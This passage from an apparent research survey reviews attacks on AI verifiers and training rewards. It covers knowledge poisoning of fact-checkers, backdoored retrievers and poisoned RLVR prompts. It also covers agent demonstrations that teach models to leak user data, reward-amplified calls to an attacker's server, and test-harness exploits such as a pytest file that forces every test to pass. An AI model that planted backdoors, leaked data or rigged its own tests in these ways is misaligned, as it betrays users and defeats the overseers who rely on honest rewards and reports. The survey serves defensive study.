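*ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studs attacks on a fact-checker that may read true evidence alongside planted text, which is harder to mislead than one that reads only planted text. The attacker knows which claim the verifier will check, can search the web, and can add a few short passages to the verifier's collection, but can't edit or delete existing ones. The attacker knows nothing about the verifier's model, its retriever or the contents of its collection. The passages are ordinary prose with no hidden commands, so the attack is knowledge poisoning, not prompt injection.

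The attacker can't test passages on the real verifier, so the method tests them on a stand-in, a language model acting as the fact-checker. A tool first searches the web for snippets that contradict the verdict the attacker wants. Another language model then writes a passage, and the stand-in reads it alongside three of those snippets. If the stand-in doesn't give the wanted verdict, the writing model analyzes the failure and tries a new approach, up to fifty times. Between 26% and 46% of passages produced the wanted verdict from the stand-in on the first attempt. The attacker also adds search terms to the finished passage so that a retriever is more likely to select it.

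One of the target claims was that the capital of the Netherlands is not Amsterdam. Flat denials and an invented historical reform both failed on the stand-in. The passage that succeeded described Amsterdam as the constitutional capital and The Hague as the capital in practice, so a verifier could accept all the true evidence and still give the wrong verdict.

The team took 100 claims from each of four benchmarks, half of them true and half false. They planted up to five passages per claim and tried the same passages on 11 language models. With five planted, the attack produced the opposite verdict 86% of the time when the verifier retrieved five passages and 75% of the time when it retrieved ten. The 75% figure is more informative because the verifier had more true evidence to read. When it retrieved ten passages, at least half were clean, whereas in the team's retrieval tests, planted passages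 made up about 92% of the results when only five were retrieved.

With one planted passage per claim in a collection of 5.4 million, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, gave the attacker's verdict 58% of the time. Llama might have judged some of those claims wrongly without the attack, because the team kept claims that GPT-4o judged correctly from clean evidence and didn't screen them with any other model. GPT-4o's figure of 44% doesn't have this problem. The table gives GPT-4o's results with ten retrieved passages for both this attack and PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack by Zou and colleagues (2025) in which a model writes misleading passages without first looking up the evidence against them.

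| Benchmark | PoisonedRAG, one passage | ADMIT, one passage | PoisonedRAG, five passages | ADMIT, five passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (general knowledge) | 19% | 44% | 49% | 63% |
| HealthVer (health) | 22% | 21% | 43% | 59% |
| SciFact (science) | 28% | 48% | 75% | 82% |
| Climate-FEVER (climate change) | 37% | 40% | 62% | 67% |

The retriever returned nearly all the passages from both attacks, so the difference came from how persuasive the passages were. When the team removed the stand-in verifier and the collected counter-evidence, success against another model, o1-mini, fell by about 32 points. Most of the attacks that stopped working ended in a verdict of "not enough information". Planted commands (prompt injection) did much worse, reversing at most 11% of GPT-4o's verdicts on any benchmark with five passages.

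Letting the verifier run its own searches didn't help. An agent that wrote its own queries reached the verdict the attacker wanted on 88% to 94% of claims with five planted passages. Each search returned five passages, and the agent found at least 98% of the planted ones, so further searches probably returned much of the same text.

Verifiers were easiest to mislead about claims they were least able to judge. On a separate set of general-knowledge claims, the attack succeeded 52% of the time where GPT-4o had been right both with and without retrieval, and 98% of the time where it had been unable to decide either way. This is a problem for a reward, because developers give verifiers a search tool to handle claims that a model can't settle from memory.

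The fact-checkers in this study judged only the text. Wu and colleagues note that real fact-checkers also use the source, publisher and date. A verifier might discount a passage because it comes from an unknown website, but it can't do that if the reward function gives it only the text.

### Fact-checkers that split a claim into questions

Some fact-checkers divide a claim into smaller questions and search for each one separately, which weakens ordinary poisoning. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a story that the actor Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. Planted passages that repeat the story don't answer the question of where it was first published, and a search on that question leads to a satirical website.

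Their attack uses a model to divide the claim in advance into up to ten questions, plan false answers that agree with one another, and write passages to support each answer. They tested it on two such fact-checkers, DEFAME and InFact, using real claims with an average of 823 stored pieces of evidence each. With planted items equal to 1% of the clean ones, or about eight per claim, the attack reversed 42.4% of DEFAME's verdicts and 46.0% of InFact's, compared with 33.5% and 35.8% for PoisonedRAG.

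Planted items made up a far larger share of what the verifiers read than of what the collection held:

| System | Planted items relative to clean ones | Planted share of retrieved evidence | Verdict reversed | Any wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | 1% | 64.8% | 42.4% | 55.8% |
| DEFAME | 8% | 95.1% | 63.6% | 74.7% |
| InFact | 1% | 25.4% | 46.0% | 65.3% |
| InFact | 8% | 82.7% | 59.9% | 77.0% |

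The last column includes verdicts that the evidence is insufficient or conflicting. ADMIT's success rate counts these inconclusive verdicts as failed attacks, but they can still distort a reward. A true claim loses its credit under the VeriScore rule if the verdict becomes inconclusive, and a false answer that the verifier would have rejected may receive the full reward under Binary RAR if the evidence looks mixed.

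Fact-checkers usually explain their verdicts, which shows the attacker what evidence to overcome. In one example, a fact-checker rejected the claim that a New Zealand food bill banned gardening, because people could still grow food for themselves. An attacker can address this reason with a passage about strict registration rules for sharing and trading food, but not by merely stating that the bill restricts gardening. The explanation also reveals which questions decided the verdict, so the attacker can concentrate passages on them.

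The attacker gained more from knowing where to concentrate the passages than from tailoring the answers. Spreading the passages evenly lowered success at the 1% level from 42.4% to 34.6% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 33.6% on InFact, while dropping the tailored answers lowered it by less than three points on either system. With more passages to plant, the attacker could cover every question and gained less from the explanations.

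Someone attacking a training run usually wouldn't have this help, because outsiders don't see the verifier's reasoning. They could get it if the developers had released the verifier or built it on a fact-checking service that anyone can query.

### Misdirecting the search through wording

A policy can't normally plant pages, but it chooses the wording of its answer. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who can only reword a claim, while trying to keep its meaning, and can't change the evidence.

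Some rewrites of a claim disrupt the fact-checker's search by using unfamiliar names or scattering the key words among background details. Others make the reasoning harder with double negatives, conditions or true but irrelevant statements. A rewrite can also replace a plain fact with a chain of indirect references that the fact-checker has to resolve before it can look up the claim. A group of language models proposes a rewrite, tests it on a stand-in fact-checker and revises it, with a separate check for changes of meaning.

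On 1,642 claims, about half of them true, the rewrites succeeded 18.8% of the time against a system called LEMMA, 19.5% against HiSS and 31.4% against DEFAME. Older attacks that misspell words or swap characters succeeded at most 12.1% of the time. DEFAME's accuracy fell from 78.7% to 53.7%, little better than guessing. If there were equal numbers of true and false claims and every verdict counted as an acceptance or a rejection, $t-f$ would be twice the accuracy minus one, so it would have fallen from about 0.57 to 0.07. A reward based on such a verifier would still favour the truth on average, but only slightly.

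These success rates need careful interpretation, partly because the final check on meaning was fairly loose. A rewrite could pass if it didn't contradict the original, and people reviewed the doubtful cases. Adding a condition can change what a claim asserts, so a different verdict on the rewritten claim may sometimes be reasonable. The rates also count both true claims that the verifier rejected and false claims that it accepted, but a policy gains only from the second kind.

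In other ways, a policy's task is easier than this attacker's. The policy doesn't have to keep the meaning of an earlier sentence, and it doesn't need a stand-in for the verifier because the real one scores every attempt. Binary RAR would be directly exposed because it uses the answer as its search query. The VeriScore reward splits the answer into claims, which may remove some of the confusing wording.

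### A retriever that hides the evidence

A verifier can receive misleading evidence even when every page in its collection is true. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) tampered with the retriever, the model that selects passages from the collection. Developers often download retrievers from public repositories, and the attacker in this study supplies one with a hidden trigger. The retriever normally works as expected, but when a question contains the trigger, such as the word "author", it ranks irrelevant passages above useful ones.

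The team tested agents on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets and scored their answers by F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. On ordinary questions, the altered retriever changed the score by less than two points. The trigger lowered it by 18.8 to 30.9 points. Ordinary questions that happened to contain "author" also set off the attack. This would matter in training because an outsider can't insert trigger words into the prompts.

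In a second version, the attacker chose an existing page about Pavia Cathedral and trained the retriever to keep returning it. On at least 99.8% of triggered questions, the page appeared in every search round. The agents ran about one more round than usual, but their answers were still much worse.

These agents answered questions and didn't check claims, so the drop in score is weak evidence of how often a verifier would err. But the method would work even on a frozen collection. Such a retriever could lead Binary RAR to give a false answer full marks by hiding the passages that contradict it, or lead VeriScore to deny a true claim credit by hiding the passages that support it.

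### Newer models and planted agreement

Most of the models in the fact-checking experiments date from 2024 or early 2025. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 models, most of them newer, on a related task. Each model answered 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The researchers replaced one to three of the top search results with pages promoting a product or service, and counted the attack as successful if the model recommended it.

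The success rate was 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with an average of 13.4%. These rates are far below ADMIT's, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the gap to better models. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash still recommended the attacker's choice 25.8% of the time.

A low rate on this task may not carry over to verification. GPT-5.4-mini searched little, and the researchers suggest that GPT models rely on what they already know. It presumably knew less about an AI agent called OpenClaw, and when they asked it which OpenClaw add-on to install, it endorsed an invented one in all ten attacked cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the invented add-on in all ten, but it also denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons were genuine in eight of ten cases with no attack. A verifier that behaved like GPT-5.4-mini here would accept planted claims about unfamiliar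 subjects, and one that behaved like Claude would reject true answers about them.

Commands hidden in web pages succeeded only 0.3% of the time across the 13 models. A page that imitated an official institution succeeded 14.2% of the time, a group of apparently independent pages 24.8%, and a forged authority with other pages citing it 37.2%. On Gemini 3 Flash, raising the number of agreeing pages from one to three increased the success rate from 39% to 77%, while repeating one source made almost no difference. Several differently written pages by one attacker can therefore still mislead a verifier that ignores duplicates. The theory of corrupted observers predicts this weakness when observers aren't independent.

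Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, review 34 studies of search and research agents, including HAE-GEO and Breadcrumbing. In HAE-GEO, by Bi and colleagues, agents became worse at recognizing suspicious evidence when the planted pages supported one another. In Breadcrumbing, by Li and colleagues, further searching often diluted the effect of a single planted page, but an attacker who could add one result to every search did much better. Searching more therefore reduces the influence of an outsider with one page, but does not protect a verifier against someone who controls part of the search service.

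Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, built an attack in which a language model compares forged documents that misled an agent with ones that didn't, and uses the differences to write new strategies. The agent receives descriptions of earlier attack strategies as a defence. The team tested five models on questions that take several steps to answer. In phases where the attack had moved ahead of the defence, it disrupted between 64.2% and 74.6% of answers on average.

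In most of those cases the agent refused to answer rather than adopt the forgery. Averaged over the models and datasets in the first round, agents adopted the forged evidence on about 27% of questions and refused to answer on about 48%. An older attack called AuthChain disrupted only 55.7% of answers, but agents adopted its forgeries on about 51% of questions. AuthChain would probably work better for getting a falsehood rewarded, while the newer attack would be more useful for keeping true answers from being rewarded when the reward depends on finding support.

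### How easily outsiders can change the pages

In all the experiments that used planted text, the researchers put it into the collection or the search results themselves. An outsider would first have to get it there. Wu and colleagues and He and colleagues both defend the assumption that an outsider could do so by citing *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini and colleagues, 2024), which examined the public snapshots of Wikipedia. Someone who knows when the next snapshot is due can edit a page just before it, and the snapshot keeps the edit even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live site. A developer's stored web pages have the same weakness, although the attacker would have to guess when the developer would collect them.

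In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a report. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where the public can post, and more than half of those came from Reddit. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same pages for differently worded questions. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison group. An attacker can therefore use an ordinary search engine to find pages that often come up on a topic, without having to predict an agent's queries.

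The team then simulated an attack called WARP. They added about 13 words promoting an invented business or product to the search snippet of one frequently retrieved page. They changed the text on its way to the agent and posted nothing on the real web. The agent Co-STORM retrieved the altered page in 60.6% of runs, and its report mentioned the invented name in about half of those, or 30.7% of all runs. Across the three agents, the page was retrieved in 57% to 76% of runs, and 38% to 51% of those runs produced a mention. When the agents received whole discussion threads, the planted text made up at most 4% of the words, but 30% to 53% of the runs that retrieved the altered thread still produced a report mentioning the name.

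The attack's success depended on the topic. When the altered page came up, an invented roadside-assistance company appeared in at least two thirds of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%. For questions about weight-loss supplements, few public discussion pages came up repeatedly, so an attacker had little to edit. No source contradicted the invented names, which made the task easier than getting a verifier to reject a well-documented fact.

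An attacker's reach also depends on which sites a system relies on. In reports by Google's Gemini Deep Research, 12.1% of citations pointed to sites with public posts, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI Deep Research. Zhang and colleagues didn't attack either product, because that would have meant publishing false text on the live web. None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed included a complete poisoning attack on a commercial product.

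People do attempt this kind of manipulation. After an early version of the WARP paper became public, several online communities reported that they had been targets of posts meant to influence AI answers, and they changed how they moderate. One of them discusses medical supplements, so the researchers ran another simulation with 460 questions about high-risk supplements. With one altered page, the agent recommended a nonexistent compound 10% of the time. The researchers assumed that moderators would leave the planted text in place, but on a well-run forum they might remove it.

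### Aiming at a reward instead of a fact-checker

The fact-checking attacks start from a known claim, whereas someone attacking a training run would have to guess which questions it will use and what mistakes the policy will make. WARP avoids part of this problem by targeting a topic, but it is designed only to get a name into a report.

These experiments also judge each claim separately, so they don't show whether a passage that gets a false answer accepted also gets the true one rejected. For example, a verifier that accepted that The Hague is in practice the capital of the Netherlands might still accept Amsterdam as the capital.

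The success rate an attacker needs depends on how often the policy already answers correctly. In the earlier example where half of the policy's answers are true and a tenth repeat the planted falsehood, training reinforces the falsehood only if the verifier accepts it more than about 55% of the time. On the hard question where only 2% of answers are true, about 7% is enough. ADMIT's success rates against GPT-4o with a single passage, 21% to 48%, fall between these thresholds. These rates are averages over true and false claims, so the result for any particular falsehood could differ. But if the rates for false claims are similar, a single planted passage is much more likely to make training reinforce a falsehood on questions the policy usually gets wrong.

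## Experiments that poison training tasks, reference answers and environments

An attacker who supplies the training tasks doesn't have to guess which questions will come up in training, as someone who plants a web page does. The attack may also succeed without the verifier making a mistake. In most of the experiments below, the verifier checks exactly what its developers intended, and its verdicts are correct. The attacker changes the task, or the environment in which the policy attempts it, so that an unwanted behaviour accompanies a correct answer.

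These attacks usually aim to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. A backdoored model behaves normally in ordinary tests, so its developers may release it without noticing the backdoor.

### Tasks that reward harmful answers

In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by adding 200 prompts to an RLVR dataset, without changing the verifier or the reference answers.

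Each poisoned prompt joins an ordinary problem, such as a maths question, to a harmful request. Instructions and two worked examples give the policy two options: answer both parts, or refuse and stop at once. The verifier compares only the maths answer with the reference, so a response that answers both parts earns 1 if the maths is right, and a refusal earns 0 because it contains no maths answer. If three of eight responses comply and get the maths right, and the other five refuse, GRPO gives each compliant response an advantage of about +1.29 and each refusal about −0.77. The update makes every word of the compliant responses more likely, including the harmful part.

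The verifier would also accept a response that solved the maths problem and then declined the harmful request, so the attack depends on prompts that tend to make the policy comply with both. Guo and colleagues tested candidate prompts on other models, from the Llama 3 family, and kept those that produced responses that were both correct and harmful. Without this filter, the attack's success rate on one benchmark fell from 59.0% to 9.3%.

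They also favoured prompts for which some responses passed and others failed. If a share $p$ of the responses in a group passes, the total push towards those responses is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest when half pass. Dropping this second step lowered success to 42.6%.

Poisoned prompts made up 1.5% to 2.4% of the datasets, which had about 8,000 maths, 10,000 coding and 13,000 science tasks, although the abstract gives the rate as less than 2%. The number of poisoned prompts mattered more than their share, since the attack worked about equally well in larger and smaller datasets. The table shows the results for maths training.

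| Model | Attack success after clean training | Attack success after poisoned training | Maths accuracy, clean | Maths accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.5% | 74.4% | 62.1% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.6% | 67.1% | 64.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.2% | 64.3% | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 25.7% | 73.2% | 21.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.7% | 75.7% | 37.9% | 38.1% |

Poisoning raised the average success rate across all five models and three kinds of task from 15% to 69%. The abstract reports a 73% average loss of safety, which is hard to match to these results. Without the trigger, the poisoned models scored within one point of the cleanly trained ones on safety tests, so neither those tests nor the accuracy figures would have revealed the attack.

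The success rates can overstate how often a single response is harmful, because an attack counts as successful if any of eight responses is harmful. A 69% success rate could mean that anywhere from 14% to 69% of individual responses are harmful.

To test whether the attack would persist, Guo and colleagues applied four defences to a finished 3-billion-parameter model. Two add protective text to the prompt, one compares the model's words with a second model's as it writes, and one briefly fine-tunes the model on 100 clean examples. The attack still succeeded 56.5% to 61.5% of the time. The last two defences worked much better on a backdoor planted by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. They cut its success rate to 28.5% and 23.5%.

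These tests don't show whether the backdoor would survive further reinforcement learning on clean tasks. None of the four defences screens the training prompts, where this attack may be easiest to catch. The poisoned prompts contain openly harmful requests, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their long triggers are easier to detect than the short ones common in fine-tuning attacks.

An attacker could instead change a reference answer. The verifier would then accept one particular wrong answer to that prompt and reject all others, including correct ones. Training would teach the accepted answer if the policy ever produced it, and otherwise the prompt would provide no signal. Rad and colleagues flipped verdicts at random, but few studies seem to have directly examined deliberate corruption of chosen reference answers or hidden tests.

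### Poisoned preferences and poisoned prompts

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that GRPO with rule-based rewards is essentially robust to preference poisoning, in which an attacker flips the labels that record which of two answers people prefer. This seems to conflict with the RLVR backdoor. A reward model trained on flipped labels can learn to favour harmful answers when a trigger is present, but a rule that compares a maths answer with a reference uses no preference labels for this attacker to flip.

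The two findings are compatible because they assume attackers with different access. Sanderson and colleagues consider an attacker who can alter preference labels in a training run that one trusted operator controls. Guo and colleagues consider an attacker who can add prompts and exploits a verifier that ignores most of the response. The protection also comes from the rule, not from GRPO, which accepts scores of any kind. If developers used GRPO with a learned judge such as OpenRM, an attacker could poison the pairs of answers used to train the judge.

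Sanderson and colleagues' own experiments cover pipelines with several training stages. Poisoning about 90 (2%) of the 4,500 refusal examples used in fine-tuning made models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference training afterwards reduced this rate to nearly zero, but the backdoor remained dormant. With direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, a small Qwen model complied every time after the attacker poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs, whereas poisoning up to 4% of the refusal examples alone had no effect.

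In a pipeline that used a reward model, poisoning either stage alone had little effect, but poisoning both succeeded on the larger models. A developer who tests each stage separately would therefore underestimate the risk.

Clean preference training probably suppressed the backdoor because the preference data favour harmless answers. A verifier that checks only whether the policy completed a task does not provide this correction.

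### Environments that corrupt demonstrations

Developers often train agents on recorded demonstrations. A stronger "teacher" model attempts tasks on websites or with software tools, and the developer fine-tunes a smaller "student" on the records. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who controls one of those tools or some of the web pages but can't alter the training data directly.

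The attacker hides an instruction in a tool's output or a web page. The teacher model follows it by sending the user's private data to an outside server, then continues the task. The record looks like a success, so it enters the student model's training set.

Boisvert and colleagues tested this on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and WebArena, a set of simulated websites. They poisoned 200 of the 4,000 τ-Bench records and 1,242 of the about 54,000 WebArena records. The WebArena records also had to pass through one model that labelled each record with a goal and another that judged its quality.

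The abstract reports that a small number of poisoned demonstrations can produce a leak rate of over 80%. For environment poisoning, the students leaked data on 100% of τ-Bench tasks and 91.7% of WebArena tasks when the hidden text appeared again. That text is itself a prompt injection, and it worked on 17% and 41% of tasks, respectively, before fine-tuning, so the effect of the training is the increase from those rates. The poisoned students' task success on τ-Bench also rose from 22.6% to 43.8%, so a developer who looked only at performance would see an improvement.

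The team ran four safety models over the environment-poisoned records to see whether screening would have caught them.

| Screening model | WebArena: poisoned records caught | WebArena: clean records flagged | τ-Bench: poisoned records caught | τ-Bench: clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
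| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |

AprielGuard's result on WebArena is the only good one, but it would still leave about 380 poisoned records, more than the 225 at which the attack began to work when the team added poisoned records to the dataset directly. On τ-Bench, the most sensitive screener would leave 158 poisoned records, and 100 were enough for a 97.1% leak rate when the team added them directly.

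Leak rates were still at least 84.6% when two safety models monitored the finished agents. In a related test, a detector that looks for unusual activity linked to changes in a model's weights caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and all of them on WebArena.

All of these backdoors came from fine-tuning on demonstrations. Boisvert and colleagues ran one reinforcement learning test, in which they used GRPO to train an already backdoored τ-Bench student on 200 clean tasks, with a reward for completing each task. After three passes through the data, task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the leak rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during this training and the reward did not depend on leaks, so the student received no training signal against leaking.

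The test shows that a backdoor can survive reinforcement learning, but not that a poisoned environment can implant one during training. A policy that leaked data while completing its task would earn the same reward as one that only completed the task. GRPO would favour the leak over ordinary success only if leaking raised the reward.

### An outside server that supplies correct answers

In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) built an attack in which the unwanted action raises the reward. The attacker first poisons the fine-tuning data with examples of a model sending the user's question to an outside server. After fine-tuning, the model does this at most 0.2% of the time. The developer then runs GRPO with clean tasks, an uncompromised verifier and unmodified code. The attacker's server returns correct answers, so responses that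 consult it score above the group's average and GRPO reinforces the behavior.

Qwen3-8B, an open model, made no calls to the server for the first 144 training steps, but was calling it on nearly every training prompt by step 300. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, began calling it at about step 40 and reached 98%. The rates on unfamiliar questions were lower, about 20% for Qwen and 13% for Haiku. The attack failed on a version of the Qwen model whose fine-tuning data contained less poison, which fits the theoretical point that GRPO can only reinforce what the policy already produces.

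The server's owner can read every question the policy sends and can also influence what the policy learns. In one test on Qwen3-8B, the server's replies included a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer and an instruction to copy it. GRPO doesn't train the policy on a tool's output, but it does train the policy on any words it copies from that output into its answer. On 103 new questions about printers, mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68%, and the bias persisted even when the model didn't contact the server. Replacing the recommendation with insecure code raised the rate of insecure answers from 6% to 72%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisement but still learned to send its questions to the server.

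Existing monitors did not reliably detect the calls to the server. A safety classifier flagged 13 of 409 sampled responses, but none for contacting the server. When Lai and colleagues used a language model to audit transcripts, only one of its 22 flags was correct. They add that a reviewer looking specifically for odd tool use would probably notice the calls.

The attack requires poisoned data at an earlier stage, some overlap between the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning tasks, and a sandbox with outbound internet access. Blocking that access would prevent the policy from reaching the server and earning the extra reward.

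### Answers from untrusted computers

Sanderson and colleagues assume a single trusted operator, which excludes decentralised GRPO. In that setup, separate computers generate answers, exchange them and each update their own copy of the model. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) tested what happens when one of four computers is malicious.

The malicious computer submits answers that reach the correct result but contain extra content. The honest computers' verifiers reward these answers, so the honest models learn the extra content along with the solution. This attacker can put the unwanted answer straight into the group, whereas someone who plants a web page has to wait for the policy to produce it.

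In tests on 1.5-billion-parameter models, the honest models were inserting an arbitrary phrase into nearly all their maths answers within 40 rounds of training. An attack that taught them that two and two make five succeeded about 90% of the time. One that taught them to import a software library of the attacker's choice succeeded in just over half of cases, and the attacker could add malicious code to that library later. Another attack more than doubled the length of their answers. Hiding the reference answers from the computers didn't stop the two attacks the team retested, because the attacker could attempt each problem several times and submit the most common result.

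The team tried two defences. In the first, each honest computer checks whether its own copy of the model could plausibly have produced every word of an answer. This stopped the phrase and the library import, but not the false arithmetic, because "five" was plausible enough to pass. In the second, a separate judge model reads the whole answer. This also stopped the phrase and the import, and the honest models eventually unlearned the false arithmetic, but the judge rejected about a quarter of good, honest solutions. Neither defence stopped the overlong answers, which were correct and came from the model itself.

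### Opponents and simulators

Other work on third-party environments uses conventional reinforcement learning agents, small networks that learn to play a game or control a robot. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply-chain backdoor attack (SCAB) on agents that practise against a downloaded opponent. The opponent occasionally makes a trigger sequence of moves, such as standing still for four turns. If the learner responds with the moves the attacker wants, the opponent starts losing on purpose, so the learner earns extra reward under the game's unaltered scoring.

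The opponent had a 3% chance of starting the trigger at each opportunity during training. Across three Atari games, two learning algorithms and two network designs, the trigger worked between 31% and 91% of the time. It was most reliable in Boxing, against an agent whose network had a memory of earlier play. That agent's average score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when trigger moves made up 30% of its opponent's play. Further training against normal opponents weakened the trigger only modestly. In another game, 128,000 extra steps lowered its success rate from 83.2% to 69.5%.

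In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) put the attack in the simulator. If the trigger appears and the agent doesn't take the attacker's chosen action, the simulator replaces the agent's next few actions with random ones. Random actions nearly always do badly, so the agent learns from its ordinary reward to take the chosen action when the trigger appears. The attacker doesn't need to see or change that reward. The backdoor also worked on a physical robot.

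Language model developers also use environments that other people build. Whoever controls how such an environment responds could likewise make one behaviour earn more reward without changing the scoring. Neither study tests this on a language model.

### Compromised software packages

Coding tasks usually depend on third-party packages, whose code runs in the same sandbox as the policy's work and sometimes the tests. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test of Codex, OpenAI's deployed coding agent, that involved no model training. NVIDIA's security team built a malicious package that wrote a file of project instructions, which Codex treats as trusted. Codex followed the file, added an unwanted delay to the program and left the change out of its summary. OpenAI concluded that this didn't significantly increase the risk that a compromised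 package already poses. In a training run, a compromised package that can run code beside the tests may be able to change their results even without injecting instructions.

Attackers have compromised a package that AI developers use. On March 24, 2026, two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package for AI software, appeared in the Python Package Index, according to Datadog Security Labs. They collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. The OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026) also reports the theft of credentials and adds that the code opened a backdoor into affected systems. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the LiteLLM team suspected someone had taken over an account with permission to publish the package.

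Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor, which supplies training data, confirmed a major breach through LiteLLM. The known harm is stolen information, with no sign that anyone altered tasks or rewards. There is no publicly known case of a compromised package or third-party environment corrupting a language model's rewards during training, although a developer might not notice or disclose one.

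## Audits of test harnesses and other automatic graders

A policy can interfere with its own tests even without a compromised package, because on most coding tasks the harness runs the policy's code, often in the same container as the tests. Several teams have audited graders of this kind, mostly in benchmarks, which measure finished models. Anyone can read a public benchmark's code, but developers usually keep their training environments private.

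Some audits show only that a flaw exists. In others, auditors instruct a model to cheat and count how often it succeeds. In a few, they leave a chance to cheat in an ordinary task and record whether models take it unprompted. Showing that a flaw exists doesn't show that models will exploit it unprompted, because an auditor with the grader's source code may find a flaw that no model in training would ever find.

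### From a submission to a reward

In a typical coding task, the policy edits a repository inside a container (a kind of sandbox) or submits a patch, which is a list of changes. The harness then copies in the tests, runs a test program and searches its printed output for passes and failures.

The policy can interfere at each of these steps. It may find the answer in the container before it starts work. It may alter software that the test program depends on, or write the results file before the harness reads it. It may also submit a patch that works only on the inputs the tests use, without tampering with the grading setup.

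SWE-bench gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source project and runs the project's tests on the agent's patch. The harness first restores the official test files, but it doesn't remove new files the agent has added. The test program pytest automatically loads any configuration file with a certain name from the repository's top folder, and such a file can change how pytest runs and reports tests. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* describes a nine-line file of this kind that changes every test's recorded outcome to a pass, so the harness marks the bug as fixed although the faulty code is still there.

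Better tests wouldn't help, because the harness relies on results that the file has overwritten. In training, this flaw would matter most on tasks the policy can't solve, since GRPO reinforces an attempt especially strongly when it is the only one in its group to be accepted.

### Eight kinds of flaw

The same paper sorts known cases of cheating on benchmarks into eight classes of flaw.

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
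|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment | SWE-bench Verified: a file the agent adds changes how the tests report |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | NetArena: a public repository holds the answers to 5,000 questions |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs text that the agent supplied | AgentBench: the grader for database tasks treats some answers as Python code |
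| Prompt injection of a judge | A judge model obeys the answer it should assess | WebArena: nothing separates the agent's answer from the judge's instructions |
| Weak string matching | The grader accepts the right words anywhere in an answer | WebArena: one long list of numbers plus "yes" and "no" matches many short answers |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | Some route to a score skips the real check | MLE-bench: a submission that crashes the scoring code doesn't count as a failure |
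| Trust in untrusted output | The grader reads a result that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE: the score comes from a file in a folder open to the agent |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that its task doesn't require | AgentBench: a container runs with administrator rights and can control the host's other containers |

The classes overlap. For example, the paper classifies the SWE-bench flaw as an isolation failure in one place and as trust in untrusted output in another, and both descriptions fit.

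The team then built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent through an audit. The agent maps how the benchmark runs and where a model's output enters the grader. It searches the code for the eight classes of flaw, helped by conventional programs that look for risky patterns. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs the official evaluation and revises the exploit to raise the score. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run, and it can't change the benchmark beforehand.

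BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten widely used benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. It passed all 17 tasks in FrontierSWE, all 369 in OSWorld and 74 of the 75 competitions in MLE-bench. On AgentBench it passed 300 of 903 tasks, and all 300 were database tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark. Isolation failures were fairly rare but did the most damage, because a single exploit could pass every task. Gaps in scoring logic were common, but exploiting them usually took separate work on each task.

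The scores are strong evidence that the flaws exist, since the official graders produced them. The count of 219 flaws is less certain, because an AI agent found and classified them and the team presents only ten working exploits. The auditing agent could also read the graders' code, which a policy in training normally can't. Some exploits depend on knowing that code, such as one that replaces a named function inside NetArena's grader, but the SWE-bench exploit needs little more than familiarity with pytest.

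### Models told to cheat

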